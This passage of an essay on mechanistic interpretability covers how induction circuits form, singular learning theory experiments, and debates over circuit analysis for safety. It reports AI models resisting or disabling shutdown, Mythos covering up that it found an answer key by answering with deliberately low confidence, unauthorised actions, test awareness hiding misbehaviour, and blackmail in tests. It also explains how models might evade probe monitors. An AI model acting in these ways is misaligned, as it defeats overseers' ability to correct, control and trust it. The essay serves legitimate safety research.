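This kind of result is a prediction because it follows from the architecture, the data and the training rule, without examining a trained model. But it holds only under the proof's assumptions. Real text has many kinds of dependence at many distances, and a model trained on it also has MLP layers and must learn thousands of other things at the same time.

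### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is more general. It is a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a particular solution. To calculate it, one asks what share of the acceptable settings remains when the allowed error is halved:

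LLC = −log₂(share remaining), as the allowed error approaches zero

If a model has two weights, u and v, and its error is u² + v², the error is small only when both weights are near zero. The acceptable settings form a disc, and halving the allowed error halves its area, so the LLC is 1. If the error is (u + v)², it depends only on the sum, so u can rise as long as v falls by the same amount. The acceptable settings then form a long strip that keeps 71% of its area when the allowed error is halved, which gives an LLC of 0.5.

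The theory connects this number to the choice between circuits. If two solutions fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian statistics favours the one with the lower LLC by odds of roughly

n^(difference in LLC)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1. But ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that it's still a hypothesis that gradient descent tends to reach the same solutions.

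They use a second quantity, the susceptibility, to decide how to change the data. It measures how much some property of the model would shift if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example:

shift in the model = susceptibility × change in the data

The researchers divide the desired shift by the susceptibility to find the change in the data that should produce that shift. If 1% more of some text makes an attention head 0.02 units more tightly constrained, an increase of 0.1 units would require about 5% more of that text. With many heads and examples, the susceptibilities form a table, and the researchers use a matrix version of the same division.

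Wang and Murfet's first test used a two-layer transformer with no MLPs and 3 million parameters, the kind for which *Embryology of a Language Model* lists the five stages. Susceptibilities linked its induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as a rare biological term on its second appearance. They predicted that giving these tokens more weight in training would make the circuit form sooner and that ignoring them would delay or prevent its formation. They trained four models at each of four weights.

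With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed at all. With double or quadruple weight, they formed earlier and became stronger, and models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The direction of this result is unsurprising, since zero weight leaves little training signal for completing repeated patterns. But the experiment shows that the measurements identify the right tokens and that the circuit depends on them.

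The outcome of the second test was harder to predict. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets of each type. Testing a model on the left-out strings shows which method it has learned, because a model that only counts will accept them.

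Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should constrain one method more tightly than the other, and so make it less likely. One type was a correct string with two extra closing brackets at the end. Both methods reject such a string, so the added examples are consistent with either one. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
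|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More strings that are almost correctly nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal numbers of brackets | 50% |

With the first addition, all 100 models learned to count. The second made proper nesting more common. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the theory was wrong about the reason for the second. The researchers expected the new examples to raise the LLC of the counting method, but the LLC fell for both methods, and much more for nesting. They suggest that their formula is accurate only for very small changes in the data, and this change was large. Without measuring the LLC separately, nobody would have noticed that the correct prediction had a wrong explanation.

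### A check in a larger model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that others have applied such measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion, but had no independently identified circuit to compare with. Ji and colleagues used ablation and patching to find such a circuit in Pythia 1B. It predicts the next closing bracket and has 26 components that work in five stages. Removing the information about which brackets were open from the components that track it cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size hardly changed it.

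They then followed all 144 attention heads and MLP layers through Pythia's 154 checkpoints, measuring for each how steeply the error rises when its weights change slightly. Close to the trained weights, this steepness largely determines the component's LLC estimate. If the theory describes how circuits form, the steepness should change when the component's importance to the task changes.

Changes in a component's steepness and changes in its importance had a typical correlation of 0.51, but most of this comes from a trend that affects the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced the component's own importance with the median importance of all components. An estimate closer to the LLC itself, which counts how many directions the data constrain, was more specific to each component. But among the 26 parts of the circuit, its changes had a correlation of only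 0.09 with changes in importance. Ji and colleagues explain that a part already in the circuit becomes more important by producing a stronger output along directions the data had already constrained, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions.

The connection was even weaker on natural text. In the final model, the ranking of components by an LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by importance on the artificial strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of estimating the LLC moves each weight by several times its normal size, which changes what the model predicts. Earlier estimates from large models may therefore not describe the solution that training found. And because Ji and colleagues observed a finished training run without changing anything, they can't show that the LLC determines which circuits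 form.

### Is the question still unanswered?

Researchers now have some answers to this question for induction heads. They have prevented these heads from forming, made them form earlier, and identified the steps that delay their formation. The table compares each approach's predictions and the largest model on which it was tested.

| Approach | Largest model | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
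| Clamping | Two-layer transformer | Supplying all parts but one removes the plateau | Almost entirely correct |
| Suppressing attention in BERT | 12 layers | Brief early suppression helps other strategies | Gain faded with longer training |
| Tracing examples with MDA | Pythia, several sizes | Selected examples speed up induction heads | Correct |
| Ordering the data | 1.485 billion parameters | A schedule fixed in advance gives a lasting gain | 0.4% at the end, in one pair of runs |
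| Proofs | Simplified two-layer transformers | Gradient descent builds an induction head | Proved under the assumptions |
| Changing data by susceptibility | 3 million parameters | Which data favour which circuit | Right direction, one wrong explanation |
| LLC-related measures over training | 1 billion parameters, training unchanged | Changes match each component's importance | Mostly a trend across the whole model |

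Nearly all of this evidence concerns induction heads, which are unusually convenient to study because they appear early in training, do a job that can be described in a sentence, and have a known test that works on random tokens. None of these experiments explains why GPT-2 small came to use the particular heads it does to choose between "Mary" and "John", or why Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for refusing requests.

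The predictions are also mostly about direction, such as whether a circuit will form sooner or later than usual, or whether one method will become more common. They don't include the number of tokens after which a circuit will appear in a new model, and they rarely identify which heads will take part. Knowing the direction is enough for a developer who wants more or less of a familiar circuit, but it is far from enough to predict which circuits a training recipe will produce.

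MDA and susceptibilities also require a model that already has the circuit or is forming it, because both calculate their scores from that model. Wang and Murfet needed trained models that counted brackets and others that checked the nesting before they could work out which examples favoured each strategy. Developers could use these tools to make a known circuit more or less likely in their next model, but they would first have to find that circuit in an earlier one.

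## Does safety work need complete circuits?

Developers rarely have months to look for circuits before deciding whether to release a model. Researchers disagree about how much circuit analysis safety requires. In 2025 the head of Anthropic called for much more of this analysis, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete explanations and two critics argued that circuits are the wrong thing to study.

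### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues mainly that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because a model inclined to deceive may also deceive its testers, and he compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

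He acknowledges that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the share found was perhaps 3% or less. Researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected that millions existed. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but he bet that a reliable scan for very advanced AI would take longer, 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 to 2035.

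Amodei writes that progress toward a complete account is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance lets researchers diagnose more.

### DeepMind's turn to partial methods

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering of models, and explains why it stopped in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Its reasons include that features leave part of a model's activity unexplained, that models compensate when parts are removed, and that current models work through many steps and tool calls. The team suspects that models have some understandable structure, which accounts for the main drivers of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress.

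The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", practical problems that stand in for a safety goal and have a measurable result. It also advises trying the simplest method first. But it says attribution graphs, which are used for circuit tracing, should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders.

Nanda's views have changed a good deal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

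A reader commenting on DeepMind's post objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so choosing research for its expected impact may steer people away from the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should do open-ended research but thinks too many people already prefer it. The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the reliance on proxy tasks. DeepMind's own example of the danger is a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

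### Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times smaller. They argue that this much compression loses the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

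They also criticise the field's record, citing the DeepMind study of Chinchilla, which took months and gave only a partial explanation. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop.

The argument from size is strong against any summary of a whole model but weaker against a trace of one output, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and the trace can leave them out. Their article and Amodei's essay date from spring 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 audits, so the writers' views may have changed since.

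### Which limit matters for which use?

A developer might want to explain one surprising output, screen many outputs, or guarantee that a model will never do a certain thing. The limits of circuit analysis affect these uses differently, so the positions are easier to compare once the intended use is clear.

| Use | Hours per trace | Few tasks analysed | No account of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Bearable for a short answer, prohibitive for long reasoning | Minor, since a graph needs no known circuit | Hides why the model learned the behaviour |
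| Screening many outputs | Blocks it | Blocks it, because there is no known circuit to watch for | Minor |
| Guaranteeing absence | Blocks it | Blocks it | Restricts any guarantee to the present weights |

### Explaining one surprising output

If a model puts a security flaw into important code, its developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused. Google DeepMind considers finding this out easier than proving that a model is aligned, because investigators only need evidence about one incident.

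Safety researchers may not need a circuit to find out why a model misbehaves. DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority.

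Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability tools, critics worried that design choices in GPT-6 had weakened its written reasoning. Some people suggested using interpretability instead, but experts replied that it wasn't good enough yet.

At least one release audit has included attribution graphs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the company experimented with them in its alignment assessment, along with sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The assessment also included automated audits of thousands of transcripts and a review of training data. The card's summary doesn't attribute any finding to the graphs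 alone. The card shows that Anthropic could use tracing on a far more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not whether tracing found anything that less demanding methods would have missed.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a long section on the model's internals. Its headings cover aggressive actions, cover-ups and awareness of being tested. None mentions attribution graphs, though the analysis may still have used them.

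One of the cover-ups began when Mythos came across the answer key to its task. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic examined this with an activation verbaliser, a language model that puts another model's activity into words. According to the verbaliser, Mythos had decided to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". Mythos then did so, which supports this reading. But verbalisers also produce guesses when they lack information, and nobody can see how they arrive at their descriptions.

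The audit also gives a good reason to study connections as well as features. When Mythos took unauthorised actions on its computer, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten explains that they had also contributed to thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The features' labels were accurate, but they didn't show how the features affected the model's later reasoning.

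An attribution graph is meant to supply that information, but the researchers discovered the effect by suppressing the features, without needing a full trace. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question which practical uses need explanations as precise as those from attribution graphs. The Mythos case suggests that fixing a behaviour needs more precision than noticing it.

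None of this explains how the model learned to behave that way. A project supervised by DeepMind's team addressed part of that question by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. The base model could also backtrack and correct itself if someone supplied the "Wait". When the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The extra training had apparently taught the model when to backtrack more than how. The researchers reached this conclusion without tracing a circuit, though the comparison doesn't show why training had that effect.

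### Screening many outputs

Analysts would need 500 to 1,000 years of full-time work to screen a million outputs with attribution graphs, at one to two hours each. Automatic annotation at 5 cents per graph would cost $50,000, but each graph would cover only one token, and someone would still have to decide which graphs looked dangerous.

Linear probes are far cheaper. In the simplest version, researchers average a model's activity over examples that involve some concept, do the same for examples that don't, and subtract:

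v = average with the concept − average without it

score = v · x

Here x is the activity on a new piece of text, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the average activity is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) on texts that look like tests and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) on ordinary ones. Then v is (0.8, 0, 0.3). New activity of (0.5, 0.7, 0.4) scores 0.52, and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.11. If the threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, about 0.48, the probe would flag the first text but not the second.

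In a real model, x might have 5,000 numbers, so the probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token. A model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications per token, about 200,000 times as many. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

Fast screening still leaves work for slower methods. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million outputs are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would pick out 90 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Tracing one token in each flagged output would take roughly 10,000 to 20,000 hours. DeepMind therefore suggests using probes as a first layer of monitoring and AI agents to investigate the flagged cases.

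Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of attribution graphs and probes on the same safety problem. The closest evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which provide similar features. DeepMind's researchers expected probes built on these features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the probes mostly didn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind mentions one study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only text.

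However, researchers must know what they are looking for before they can build a probe. Lindsey and colleagues therefore see the methods as complementary, with autoencoders and attribution graphs suggesting hypotheses that probes can test. A graph could reveal an unexpected step on a few prompts, and researchers could then use a probe to look for that step in millions of outputs. The probe may still miss forms of a concept that were absent from its training examples. If developers train a model to lower the probe's score, the model may learn to represent the concept in a way the probe can't detect.

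Researchers can use the same vector v to change behaviour as well as to detect a concept. Subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activity, which is called steering, weakens the concept. Anthropic used steering when Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed. The model had become much better at recognising tests. After researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

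In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used this case to argue for simple methods. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research. This is the strongest direct comparison available, but it tests only control of one known concept, not whether either method can explain a behaviour that nobody expected.

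DeepMind also notes that the vector might have contained some misaligned concepts, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but the team doesn't think this happened. Anthropic later got a similar result with concepts related to fakeness, which it had found with another technique. Suppressing them raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on a test from 0% to 7%.

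A probe indicated test awareness in Mythos between 8 and 17% of the time. Suppressing this awareness made the model somewhat more likely to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The small effect offers limited reassurance because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it.

### Guaranteeing that a behaviour is absent

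Ordinary testing can put a limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If n independent tests show no failures, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, so it could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million requests. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can recognise tests. This is why Amodei wants to look inside models, which he hopes might one day let researchers block all jailbreaks systematically.

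To guarantee that a model will never show a certain behaviour, researchers would have to account for every route that could lead to it, including routes that are inactive on all the prompts they have tried. Current tracing falls far short of that, since it gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of attempted prompts. Even if most neurons are readable, as Cammarata claims, researchers would still have to rule out harmful combinations of them. The guarantee would also no longer hold once the developer trained the model further, unless someone could show that the new training wouldn't bring the behaviour back.

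Anthropic has tried a more modest version of this task. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and Amodei reports that some made good use of interpretability tools. DeepMind praises what seems to be the same experiment but doubts that the result would carry over to a real case. The investigators had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The teams also knew that the model had a flaw, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has no flaw or the tools missed one.

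DeepMind's team no longer aims for a guarantee, because it considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". Nanda instead wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider such a guarantee unrealistic in principle, because explanations leave out rare cases. Amodei is more hopeful, but even the scan he envisions would only have a high probability of finding problems.

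Developers don't claim to offer such guarantees. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage is "very low but not negligible". The report also covers monitoring and the security of the model's weights. In the Mythos card, Anthropic describes that model as its best-aligned so far by essentially every available measure, but warns that its current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic behaviour in significantly more advanced systems.
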